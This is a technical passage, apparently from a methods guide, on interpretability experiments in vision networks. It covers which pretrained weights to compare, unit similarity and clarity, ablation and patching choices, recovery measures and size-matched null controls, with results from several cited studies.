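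The three vision transformers in the study do not fit this comparison. Torchvision has no comparable second release of them, so Chou and colleagues treated IMAGENET1K_SWAG_LINEAR_V1 as "v1" and IMAGENET1K_SWAG_E2E_V1 as "v2". SWAG is a pretraining method that uses a much larger collection of images with hashtags. For the "linear" weights, the developers froze the pretrained network and trained only a new output layer on ImageNet. For the "end-to-end" weights, they continued training the whole network on ImageNet. The transformer comparison therefore measures the effect of fine-tuning on a network with one pretraining history, whereas the convolutional pairs mostly compare two complete training recipes. The prediction was right in 80 of 99 comparisons for the convolutional networks but only 12 of 27 for the transformers, and all three transformers improved on aircraft in their "second version".

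Training settings can matter even when no weight identifier records them. In a separate experiment, Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three seeds. All the networks reached 88% to 95% test accuracy, but some with similar accuracy differed sharply in how well their activations worked for new classes.

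### Comparing the units themselves

Geometry describes a whole layer, but most interventions target particular units. Dreyer and colleagues compared units directly with SemanticLens, a method that describes each one by the images that activate it. For every unit, they collected the 30 image patches with the highest activations, converted each patch into a vector with a separate vision network (DINOv2 in this comparison), and took the average. They then measured how well network M's units are represented in network N:

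S(M → N) = average, over the units u of M, of the highest cosine similarity between u and any unit of N

Among four versions of ResNet-50, the second torchvision release matched the others best overall, and the original matched them poorly. Dreyer and colleagues note that how well a version matches the others correlates with its accuracy and length of training. Four networks are too few to separate the effects of these two factors from those of other changes in the training recipe, such as augmentation.

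The original ResNet-50, for example, has a unit for mop-like textures that it uses for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white corded coat. The second release has a unit specific to the dog. The original also has a unit for a spotted texture that it uses for both burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers. If these descriptions are right, ablating the mop unit in the original should reduce accuracy on both mops and Komondors, while ablating its nearest counterpart in the second release should reduce it only on Komondors. Dreyer and colleagues did not run this test, which anyone with both sets of weights could run.

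They also found that ResNets of similar size matched better than ResNets of different size. In the last feature layers, however, ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 with batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training) resembled each other more than ResNet-50 resembled ResNet-34 or VGG-16 resembled VGG-13. Networks from the same family therefore do not necessarily have similar units.

The score uses the best match in N, which biases comparisons of size because a wider N has more chances of a good match. Width might explain part of the higher similarity of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which both have 2,048 units in their last feature layer, compared with 512 in ResNet-34. It cannot explain why VGG-16 matched ResNet-50 better than ResNet-34 did, since VGG-16 and ResNet-34 both have 512 units.

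A high score does not show that two units do the same job, either. Dreyer and colleagues note that stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, but a classifier may use them very differently. They also found that two networks can distribute a decision differently. When they estimated each unit's contribution to the class "ox", one unit of the second ResNet-50 release accounted for up to 60.8%, compared with at most 8.0% for any unit of VGG-16. These estimates come from an attribution method, which traces a prediction backwards through the network without changing anything. They suggest that removing a single unit is likely to have a more visible effect in the ResNet.

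### Are small networks easier to interpret?

Researchers often start with a small network because they expect it to be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested the opposite idea, that larger networks would have clearer units because they have more room to give each feature its own unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people can predict what activates a unit. In each trial, a participant saw the nine images that activated the unit most strongly and the nine that activated it least. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs, one strongly activating and one weakly activating, activated the unit more. The interpretability score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. They sampled 84 units from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. More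 than 1,900 people took part, and about 76,000 of their 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

The nine networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. They included four ResNet-50 variants (standard, widened, trained to resist adversarial images, and trained by the CLIP method), DenseNet-201, and two versions of ViT-B. All scored about 80% with real photographs as the example images, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. No network scored higher than InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B scored lower. Neither more parameters nor more training data raised scores. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the photographs with synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, scores fell for every network they tested this way.

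A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on the standard and CLIP versions of ResNet-50, using slightly less extreme test photographs from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they were close to chance. Some units that were easy to interpret in the easier version became hard to interpret in this one. An experimenter who names a unit after its top nine images may therefore describe only a small part of its behaviour.

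These results weakly support starting with a small test network. The smallest network did well, but the others showed no trend with size. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The standard ResNet-50 and its widened version provide the closest to a clean test. The choice of layers might have favoured InceptionV1, because Zimmermann and colleagues sampled only the final layers of its modules but also included layers inside the blocks of the ResNets. The largest network was only about the size of ViT-B, so the results don't directly cover networks ten times bigger.

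The experiment also applies only to single units. Zimmermann and colleagues explicitly assume that each feature corresponds to one unit. If a network represents wheels clearly as a direction across 30 units, each of those units may appear to respond to a mix of unrelated things and score badly. A lack of improvement in single units therefore doesn't rule out clearer features in larger networks.

Dreyer and colleagues later found larger differences between networks, using measures that need no human judges. Their "clarity" score is the average similarity between the images that most activate a unit. Other scores measure whether a unit responds to several unrelated things and whether units duplicate each other. In user studies with more than 218 people, the automatic measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgments. In the penultimate layer, units of the narrow ResNet-18 were more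 likely to respond to unrelated things, and ResNet-101 had more duplicates. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a narrow network may have too few units, so it must share them between features. Units were clearer in the ResNets than in the vision transformers, and clearer in the second ResNet-50 release than in the original.

These results are evidence against the assumption that smaller models have clearer units, at least in the last layers of ResNets. They also suggest that the training recipe affects clarity, since the two ResNet-50 releases are the same size. In controlled training on part of ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues penalised networks for having many units active at once, which made units clearer and less likely to respond to unrelated things.

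In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) modified existing networks, including ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, by replacing their linear layers with versions that produce weaker outputs when weights and inputs are poorly aligned. After fine-tuning, the networks produced much more readable maps of which parts of an image supported a decision. These maps don't establish that individual units are readable. Fine-tuning also produces a new network, so findings about it would need a separate test of whether they transfer back to the original.

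Small networks still have fewer units and connections to check, so tracing a circuit takes less time even if no single unit is easier to interpret.

### Matching the networks to the question

To test the effect of size, a researcher should compare two networks trained with the same recipe and taken from the same library. For the wheel claim, these would be the ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 weights from the first torchvision release. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 would isolate size better because they share a block design. Both releases include weights for this pair, so the researcher could also check whether any effect of size appears under each recipe.

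A study of the training recipe's effect should keep model size fixed. The two torchvision releases of ResNet-50 and timm's a1 and a2 versions provide four sets of pretrained weights to compare. However, each comes from a single training run, so a difference between two of them could come from the random seed rather than the recipe. If more runs aren't possible, the claim should cover only those weights.

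If a finding from a small ImageNet ResNet also holds in a large CLIP transformer, that is strong evidence of transfer. If it does not hold, one could look for the cause by testing a larger ResNet trained with the same recipe, then a CLIP network of similar size, and then the large transformer. CLIP's version of ResNet-50 has a modified design, so comparing it with the standard one does not perfectly isolate the effect of the training data.

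An experiment's report should give the full weight identifier, such as ResNet50_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V2, and the library version. It should also state how the images were resized and cropped, since PyTorch supplies this preprocessing with each set of weights. Running the unmodified network on the validation set before any intervention is a quick way to check that the right weights are loaded. If the paper used V2 and the ResNet-50 scores about 76%, it almost certainly has the wrong weights.

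## Choosing the intervention and the measure

After loading the right weights, the researcher has to decide which activation to change, what to replace it with and what to record afterwards. The hypothetical claim about the wheel unit specified zeroing one unit and measuring accuracy on sports cars. Other reasonable choices could give a different result in either network.

### What to change

Removing a single unit is specific and takes little compute, but it only finds features that line up with single units. Zhou and colleagues compared removing units with removing random directions in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last stage of ResNet-18. To remove a random direction, they rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. Removing a unit did more damage to its worst-hit class than removing a random direction did. Units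 are therefore better targets than random directions in those two networks, though some other set of directions could be better still.

If ResNet-152 spreads its wheel feature over 30 units, the researcher can remove a direction instead:

a′ = a − (a · d)d

Here a is the layer's activation vector at one position and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. Finding d is the hard part. A linear probe will supply a direction, but a probe can succeed on information that later layers do not use, as it did in the counting study by Huang and Chang.

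Removing a whole block shows whether accuracy depends on that block. But a block contributes to many features at once, so a drop in accuracy is poor evidence about how the network detects any one of them, such as wheels.

In a residual network, the effect of zeroing a channel also depends on whether one does it before or after the block's output is added to the residual stream. Zeroing it before the addition removes only that block's contribution, while zeroing it afterwards also removes everything that earlier blocks added to the same channel. At the end of the third stage, zeroing after the addition removes the contributions of two blocks in ResNet-18 and 36 in ResNet-152, so the same intervention would be far more drastic in the larger network.

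Tokens are the easiest targets to match across model sizes. Two vision transformers with the same image size and patch size have the same token positions, whatever their width or depth, so a claim about the token over the front wheel refers to the same position in both. Patching a token's activations shows where in the image the relevant information is at a given layer, but not which feature carries it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse targets, such as the residual stream at one position, and moving to finer ones once those have narrowed the search.

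### What to put in its place

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it suits some parts of a network better than others. In most convolutional networks, a unit's output passes through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the wheel unit outputs 0 on 95% of images and 10 on the rest. Zero is then its normal output for an image without wheels, while its mean, 0.5, is a value it never produces.

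Suppose one number in a transformer's residual stream always lies between 4 and 6. Setting it to zero removes the information in its variation, but also shifts it by about 5, to a value that no image produces. If accuracy collapses, the shift may well be the cause. Size-matched nulls, which the next section covers, help to separate the effect of the shift from that of the lost information. Replacing the number with its mean (mean ablation) would remove the information without the shift. Heimersheim and Nanda call this slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning.

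Morcos and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing more and more units. Mean ablation did significantly more damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments. A possible explanation is that their networks had ReLUs, so fixing many units at their small positive means left weak traces of many features at once, which real images rarely produce. A result from zero ablation in a ReLU network could therefore fail to repeat in a vision transformer simply because zero is an ordinary activation in the ReLU network but an extreme one in the transformer.

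The code that produces the zero can matter too. Morcos and colleagues fixed the activation itself, whereas Zhou and colleagues set the unit's weights and bias to zero. The two are equivalent in a plain layer. If batch normalisation follows the convolution, however, zero weights lead to an output of

β − γμ/σ

where μ and σ are the stored mean and spread of the unit's activations, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. The unit no longer carries information about the image, but after the ReLU its constant output may be above zero.

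Resample ablation replaces the unit's value with its value on a random image, so the replacement is always one the unit can produce. But the replacement can add false information as well as remove real information. For example, copying the wheel unit's activation on a photograph of a lorry into a run on a teapot adds evidence of wheels. The experimenter therefore has to average the results over many random images.

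Activation patching instead uses a chosen counterfactual, such as the same sports car with its wheels painted out. It is hard to make an image that differs in only one respect. Painting out the wheels also removes the car's contact with the ground and may leave an odd smooth patch. This is easier in language, where researchers can often swap one name for another and keep a natural sentence.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice of corrupted input affects the results of patching. They patched groups of layers in GPT-2 XL as it completed facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. When they corrupted the landmark's name with random noise, the layers' measured importance peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped the name for another landmark's, the peak almost vanished. Across settings, the peak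 was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the network outside its normal range, and they recommend swapping instead. Image pairs made by adding noise to pixels carry the same risk.

### What to read out

A 20-point drop on sports cars lowers overall accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.02 points. A researcher who recorded only overall accuracy would see almost no damage in either ResNet-18 or ResNet-152, and the finding would seem to transfer because the measure was too coarse to detect any difference.

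The dispute between Morcos and Zhou over selective units turned on this choice of measure. Morcos and colleagues defined the class selectivity of a unit as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The value is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then removed each unit in turn and recorded the change in loss, the error that training minimises, over the whole test set.

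Morcos and colleagues compared how selective units were for particular classes with how much damage removing them did. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In their 11-layer CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was negative, but it came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. They suggested that selective units might even harm a network, but noted that they had not tested selectivity for features such as wheels.

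Zhou and colleagues instead recorded accuracy separately for each class. They used versions of AlexNet and ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. In AlexNet trained on scenes, removing any single unit from the three convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by no more than one point, which agrees with the earlier result. In the last of those layers, however, more than half of the units lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed, and the largest drop was 50 points.

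The more selective a unit was, the more accuracy its worst-hit class lost and the less the network lost overall. Selective units therefore matter, though mostly for a few classes.

The accuracy drop in the worst-hit class is a biased measure, because the largest of many noisy drops tends to be large partly by luck. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a net loss of four images by chance counts as a drop of 8 points. Places, with 200 images per class, is less affected. Comparing the result with random directions partly corrects for this, since luck inflates their largest drop too. Picking the class on half of the images and measuring the drop on the other half also helps.

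Zhou and colleagues also ran a small test of transfer on five AlexNets, which they trained on scenes from different random starts. They fitted a model on the units of three networks to predict, from the visual concepts a unit responds to, which class its removal would hurt most. For units in the other two networks, the model predicted the right class 38.67% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for uniform guessing among 365 classes. The link between what a unit responds to and what its removal damages therefore transfers, to a useful extent, to retrained copies of the same network. The test did not vary network size or training data.

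Some of the disagreement comes from single-unit ablation itself. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that redundancy can make ablation misleading, because removing one of several units that do the same job looks harmless. It also notes that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that the rest of the network was trained with the unit present.

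Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training objective to raise or lower selectivity directly. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that, in follow-up work, raising selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (inputs altered to cause errors), while lowering it made them more robust to natural distortions. This approach requires training new networks, so it is rarely practical for a large published model.

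Any accuracy measure detects only the images on which the answer flips. The difference between two class scores, such as "sports car" minus "pickup", also shows smaller shifts. It is unaffected by anything that raises both scores equally, but it misses a change in favour of a third class, such as "convertible". Zhang and Nanda recommend the score difference over probability, which is more familiar but which they found can overlook parts of the model that push against the right answer. One reason is that a probability already near zero has little room to fall.

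Ranks can be compared between networks whose scores are on different scales, but they hide the size of an effect. Top-5 accuracy, which Morcos and colleagues used for ResNet-50, depends on the rank of the correct class, so an intervention can move that class from first place to fifth without lowering the score. Similarly, if units are ranked by how much harm their removal does, removing the highest-ranked of 1,024 units may still do very little harm.

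### Patching in vision transformers

Huang and Chang's counting study is a good test of patching because its images differ in exactly one respect. Every shape fills whole patches of the grid, so removing a shape changes only those patches. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a ViT-B/32, a Base model with 32-pixel patches, until it counted perfectly.

Their extra experiments show how the recorded outcome can affect the conclusion. In one, the source image had three shapes and the target kept only a rectangle. Copying the rectangle's vector from the source raised the answer from 1 to 2 in two middle layers, but never to 3. An experimenter who recorded only whether the patch restored the right answer would have found no effect.

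Copying more vectors did not reliably raise the network's answer. With four shapes in the source and one in the target, copying the vectors of the rectangle and one square raised the answer to 3 in two of the middle layers. The effect shrank in later layers, and the answer returned to 1 in the last three. Copying three of the four shapes never raised it to 4. Huang and Chang take this as a sign that the middle-layer vectors influence the count but do not hold it accurately. These results come from one fine-tuned network, so the effects may appear in different layers in a deeper model.

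Patching can also score the regions of an ordinary photograph. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, proposed a method, CAAP, that works as follows:

1. Run the photograph and a blank white image, and save the activations of both.
2. In the blank image's run, overwrite a 3 × 3 square of tokens with the photograph's activations, in every layer up to two-thirds of the way through the network.
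3. Let the class token read from this mixture and pass through to the output.
4. Record the score for the photograph's class, then repeat with the square centred on each token in turn.

They tested several of these choices on four Large transformers. Replacing the white image with a black, average-coloured or noisy one barely changed how well the scores identified the regions the network used. Patching a single token worked worse than patching a square. Results were best when patching stopped at an intermediate layer, because late tokens mix information from the whole scene. Huang and Chang also found that late patches to the shapes' tokens had no effect, so both studies support patching in the middle of the network.

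To evaluate the pixel rankings, Izadi and colleagues gradually blanked out the top-ranked pixels and tracked how the class score fell (deletion), then gradually revealed those pixels in a blurred image and tracked how the score rose (insertion). A better ranking gives a larger gap between the average class scores in the two tests. The table gives this gap for CAAP and then for the best of nine other methods.

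| Family | Small | Base | Large | Huge or giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 36.9 / 32.6 | 32.2 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 22.8 | not tested |
| CLIP | not tested | 35.3 / 27.6 | 41.5 / 31.0 | 29.8 / 23.6 |
| DINOv2 | 40.8 / 37.5 | 41.4 / 34.2 | 37.0 / 28.5 | 37.6 / 29.2 |
| DeiT3 | 34.8 / 39.8 | 34.7 / 34.2 | 33.3 / 35.8 | 34.9 / 32.4 |

CAAP did best in 12 of the 14 networks. The figure for the small DeiT3 looks like a copying error, since the paper's own insertion and deletion scores give 41.6, which would raise the count to 13. This is good evidence that the method transfers across sizes, but Izadi and colleagues did not compare which regions small and large networks rely on.

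The advantage transfers less well to another architecture. In the four Large transformers, CAAP beat the simpler approach of deleting each region from the input by 14 to 30 points. In the convolutional networks ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16, its lead was at most 2.2 points. Izadi and colleagues' tables show larger gaps in convolutional networks than in transformers, at 42 to 49, although they describe the convolutional gaps as smaller.

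They acknowledge that CAAP measures each region's effect on its own and does not fully model how regions work together. A region that matters only in combination with another would score low.

### When several parts carry one effect

Suppose two units, A and B, both detect wheels, and either alone is enough to produce the full score. The score for "sports car" over "teapot" is 10 on an intact photograph and 4 with the wheels painted out. Patching A's activation from the intact run into the altered one raises the score from 4 to 10. Patching A's activation from the altered run into the intact one leaves the score at 10, because B still detects the wheels. A therefore seems to contribute either 6 points or nothing, depending on the direction of the patch. If both units were necessary, the first patch would leave the score at 4 and the second would lower it from 10 to 4. Heimersheim and Nanda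 call the first arrangement an OR circuit and the second an AND circuit.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the size of this mismatch. Let Y(x, m) be the score when the network runs on input x but one part has the activation it would have on input m. With c for the clean input and k for the corrupted one,

loss from corrupting the part = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k)

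gain from restoring the part = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k)

interaction = loss − gain = Y(c, c) − Y(k, c) − Y(c, k) + Y(k, k)

For unit A, the interaction is 10 − 10 − 10 + 4 = −6. It measures how much the part's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. The interaction is zero if later layers add the two contributions. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every part, and later layers combine it nonlinearly with the part's output. The proof concerns transformers, but residual convolutional networks have a similar bypass.

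Whether researchers restore or corrupt a component can greatly change how important it appears. In GPT-2 small, one attention head helps to complete sentences such as the one about John and Mary. Restoring this head raised the score difference by 2.575 points, more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294 points, which ranked it 12th. Four backup heads, which do similar work, ranked between 4th and 12th when restored but between 15th and 128th when corrupted.

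On this task and one other, the two directions gave rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small that correlated at about 0.51. Agreement was lower in larger models, though it did not fall steadily with size. The lowest correlation was 0.15 on the first task, in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 on the second, in GPT-2 XL. Still, someone who restores activations in a small network and corrupts them in a large one could get different rankings even if both networks used the same mechanism.

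Parts that are patched together also interact with each other. A set of n parts has 2ⁿ − n − 1 subsets of two or more, and each subset can have its own interaction. Two parts have one possible interaction, ten have 1,013, and the 26 heads of the known GPT-2 circuit for this task have about 67 million. That is too many to measure, and a larger network usually has more parts that could be involved in a task.

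Scores for single parts may therefore fail to predict the effect of removing a group of them. Removing the 26 heads lowered the score difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped while the circuit was intact but favoured the wrong name after it was removed.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied only language models, but older vision experiments had similar results. When Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from a tiny digit classifier, the damage exceeded the sum of the damage from removing each unit alone. Zhou and colleagues removed groups of units from AlexNet, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random groups had a negligible effect. Removing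 one unit at a time can therefore badly understate a group's effect. A later section discusses whether larger networks compensate more for a removed part.

One precaution is to patch in both directions, which takes only one extra run per part. Another is to patch groups chosen in advance, such as all units that respond to wheels. Making the two inputs more alike also shrinks the interaction, because its upper limit is proportional to how far the change of input moves the part and everything that bypasses it. But this can make patching miss parts that matter. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues used sentence pairs that differed only in a swap of names, four heads known to help with the task dropped out of the top 26.

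### Normalised recovery

Score differences have no fixed scale. A network trained with label smoothing, for example, tends to produce smaller gaps between its scores. Zhang and Nanda follow earlier work in dividing the effect of a patch by the total effect of the corruption:

normalised recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The measure is the fraction of the score lost to the corruption that the patch restores. It is 0 if the patch does not change the score and 1 if the patch fully restores the clean score. Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same number does not change the measure. Suppose the score is the output for "sports car" minus the output for "pickup", the corruption paints over the wheels, and the patch restores the wheel unit to its value on the clean image.

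| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Raw gain | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Large | 12 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 |

The patch adds three points in both networks, which is more than half of what the wheels contributed in the small network and about a quarter in the large one. A claim that one unit carries most of the evidence from wheels would therefore hold only in the small network.

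The raw gain is still meaningful because a classifier turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. A difference of 1 makes "sports car" about 2.7 times as probable as "pickup", and a difference of 4 makes it about 55 times as probable. The patch has the same effect in both networks when measured by raw gain. Accuracy would show no effect if no third class scored higher, because "sports car" scores higher than "pickup" in every run. A report should give all three scores for each network so that readers can compute either measure.

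The recovery ratio becomes unreliable when the corruption barely changes the score. If the clean score is 3, the corrupted score 2.5 and the patched score 3.2, recovery is 1.4, although the patch moved the score by only 0.7. A few such images can dominate an average of ratios. It is safer to divide the average gain by the average effect of the corruption, or to leave out images on which the corruption changes the score by less than a threshold fixed in advance. Both networks should be tested only on images that pass the threshold in both, because otherwise the comparison could reflect a difference between two sets of images.

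## Checking that the damage comes from what was removed

Accuracy may drop after an ablation because the network lost information, or because any disturbance of that size at that place would do harm, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

The cause of the damage affects whether a finding transfers. If accuracy on sports cars falls because the network no longer has evidence of wheels, a larger network that relies on wheels should also lose accuracy when that evidence is removed. If it falls because the end of the third stage is sensitive to disturbances, the finding shows where this network is fragile, and a network with another design may be fragile somewhere else.

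Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may resemble evidence for something else or be inconsistent with the rest of the network. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. Any constant deletes all the information in the part, so any extra damage from another constant must be spoofing. For the median component of GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences about John and Mary, the best constant did 33% as much damage as the mean and 11% as much as zero. At least two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation of that component therefore came from the replacement value. This result covers one task in one language model, but mean ablation is also the usual choice for vision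 transformers.

### A disturbance of the same size

Finding the best constant requires a separate optimisation for every part. Kousar and Zia instead kept mean ablation and added a control, the size-matched null. They applied it to one attention module (or its counterpart) at a time, as follows:

1. Run 256 reference images and average each channel of the module's output over all images and tokens. Call the result x̄.
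2. Run a test image and replace the module's output x with x̄. This is the same as adding the disturbance Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream.
3. Run the image again, but leave x in place and add a shuffled copy of Δ, in which the values have moved to different channels. Use the same shuffle for every image and token.
4. Repeat step 3 with other shuffles, ten in all, and average the accuracy.

Suppose the module has four channels, with a mean output of (2, 1, 0, 1) and an output of (5, 0, 2, 1) on this image. Then Δ is (−3, 1, −2, 0). A shuffled version might be (0, −3, 1, −2). Another version keeps each value in its channel but flips some signs, as in (3, −1, −2, 0). All three have the same length, √14, but only Δ cancels what the module computed for this image.

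The content effect of a module is

C = accuracy under the null − accuracy under the ablation

in percentage points. If C is positive, the ablation did more harm than a scrambled disturbance of equal size, so some of the damage depended on what the module computed. If C is near zero, the scrambled disturbance did just as much harm, and the ablation is no evidence about the module's job.

In DeiT-Small's second layer, ablation does 9.7 points of damage and the null does 5.4, so C is 4.2. The module's content matters, but a typical disturbance of that size would have caused more than half of the damage. C also depends on the direction of the removed signal. If later layers happen to be very sensitive to that direction, removing the signal will produce a positive C even if the signal meant little.

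### When the control does more harm

The result is stranger in DeiT-Small's first layer, where ablating the attention module lowers accuracy by 1.4 points but the null lowers it by 10.1, so the content effect is about −8.7 points.

Removing this module's image-specific output harms the network far less than putting the same values in the wrong channels. A disturbance of this size can do great harm here, but the ablation shifts the activations in a direction that later layers handle well.

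Removing the module lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. The null would normally estimate how much of that harm comes from the size and place of the change alone, but here its estimate is seven times the total drop. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from lost information, which could account for all of it or hardly any. The result also doesn't mean that the module's output is harmful, since accuracy still falls without it.

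*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar reversal in small transformers that process nested brackets. Removing the directions from which a probe could read the nesting depth had a negligible effect on behaviour, while removing the same number of random directions did much more damage.

A specific disturbance can also do more harm than random ones of the same size. *Accuracy is not compatibility* (2026) examined a numerical discrepancy in the first block of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Adding the real discrepancy to the residual stream raised the model's loss to 1.25, while five random disturbances of matched size left it at about 0.50. Since size alone doesn't show whether two disturbances will do equal harm, or which will do more, each case needs its own control.

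### Single blocks in three networks

Kousar and Zia ran the test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They tested DeiT-Small and two networks that process the image in four stages, each at a lower resolution than the last. Swin-T is a transformer whose attention modules each look only within small windows of the image. MambaVision-T is a hybrid with six attention modules and six Mamba mixers, which scan the tokens in order and keep a running summary. Each of the three networks has 12 modules to test.

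To compare networks that suffer different amounts of damage, they also computed a content share:

R = √( Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² )

Here d is the damage from ablating one module, v is the part of C² that sampling noise would produce, and the sums are over all modules. R is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage of every module and 1 if the content effects are typically as large as the damage.

| | MambaVision-T | DeiT-Small | Swin-T |
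|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage from one ablation (points) | 0.34 | 2.10 | 1.66 |
| Lowest and highest content effect (points) | −0.16, +0.19 | −8.75, +4.22 | −1.25, +1.01 |
| Modules where the ablation was significantly worse | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Modules where the null was significantly worse | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Content effect averaged over modules (points) | −0.02 | −0.11 | +0.07 |
| Content share, accuracy | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
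| Content share, rank of the correct class | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.37 |

In MambaVision-T, ablating the first attention module in the third stage does the most damage, a loss of 1.13 points. A standard analysis would call this module the most important in the network, but it would have reached the same conclusion from the null, a scrambled disturbance that causes a loss of 1.29 points.

A nonsignificant content effect could still be real but too small to detect. Kousar and Zia therefore chose a margin of ±0.10 points before the main runs and checked whether the average effect lay within it. For MambaVision-T, the 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016 was well within the margin. However, the average can be small even when individual layers have large effects, because positive and negative effects cancel. DeiT-Small's average is only −0.11, although two of its layers have effects of −8.7 and +4.2.

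The content share, R, has the reverse problem. It squares each effect, so a module where the null did more harm raises R just as much as one whose content the network needs. DeiT-Small's R of 0.91 therefore does not mean that 91% of its damage came from lost content. The published results for each layer show that DeiT-Small's first layer supplies about three-quarters of its squared content effect, and without that layer R falls to about 0.46. Swin-T's first block has a lot of damage (6.7 points) but little content effect, and without it R rises from 0.24 to about 0.43. Most of the gap between the two transformers therefore comes from one module in each.

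The results do support the narrower conclusion that MambaVision-T has no content effects of more than a point. Both transformers have effects that large, so the test can detect them. But removing a single module from MambaVision-T does so little damage that large effects were hardly possible. Removing many modules together gives different results, which the next section discusses.

### Fragile positions

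In MambaVision-T, the removed content appears to explain little of the damage, and the position of the disturbance explains much of the rest. One Mamba mixer and one attention module both produce disturbances of about 19% of the length of the residual stream, but the damage is 0.08 points at the mixer and 0.58 at the attention module. Across the six attention modules, the damage from the null rises almost perfectly with the relative size of the disturbance. However, every Mamba mixer comes before the attention modules in its stage, so the experiment cannot show whether the type of module or its depth makes a position fragile.

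The fragile positions also differ between architectures. The null does the most harm at the first attention module in DeiT-Small and Swin-T, but at the fifth of the 12 modules in MambaVision-T. Finding that the first layer is critical in one of the transformers therefore gives no good reason to expect the same of the hybrid.

Even at one position, damage depends on both the size of the disturbance and how strongly later layers respond to a disturbance of that size. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, measured these separately in six training runs of Pythia-160M. They skipped one block at a time, early in training and at the end. Over training, the effect on the model's predictions grew by about two-thirds, and the skipped block's contribution grew from 39% to 59% of the size of the residual stream. When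 they scaled the disturbances to matched relative sizes, the average effect instead fell by about 9%.

On average, later layers had become slightly less sensitive, but a researcher who saw only the growing damage might conclude the opposite. Someone comparing a small network with a large one could make the same mistake. Two networks could also lose equal accuracy if the intervention makes a large change at an insensitive position in one and a small change at a sensitive position in the other.

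Dividing the damage by the size of the disturbance does not solve this, because the two are not proportional. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that the output typically changes little until a disturbance reaches a certain size, and then changes more steadily. In the Pythia runs, the response to the smallest disturbances rose over training while the response to the largest fell. Testing both networks at several matched disturbance sizes is better.

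### Accuracy, log-probability and rank

Kousar and Zia recorded accuracy, the log probability of the correct class, and that class's rank among the 1,000 classes. In MambaVision-T, the three measures lead to different conclusions.

Only the last attention module has a significant content effect on accuracy, with the ablation 0.19 points worse than the shuffled null. Almost every module has a significant content effect on log-probability, but for the last attention module the sign reverses and the null is worse. When damage is measured by rank, the ablation and the null do the same damage at that module, and the average content effect over all modules is about 2% of the average damage.

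Confidence explains the disagreement. An intervention that multiplies all the scores by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not the order of the classes. MambaVision-T has unusually low confidence, averaging 61% at 82% accuracy, because its training recipe discourages confident answers. Some ablations make it both more confident and less accurate. Kousar and Zia conclude that single modules mainly shift confidence, each in a characteristic way, and have little effect on how the network ranks the classes.

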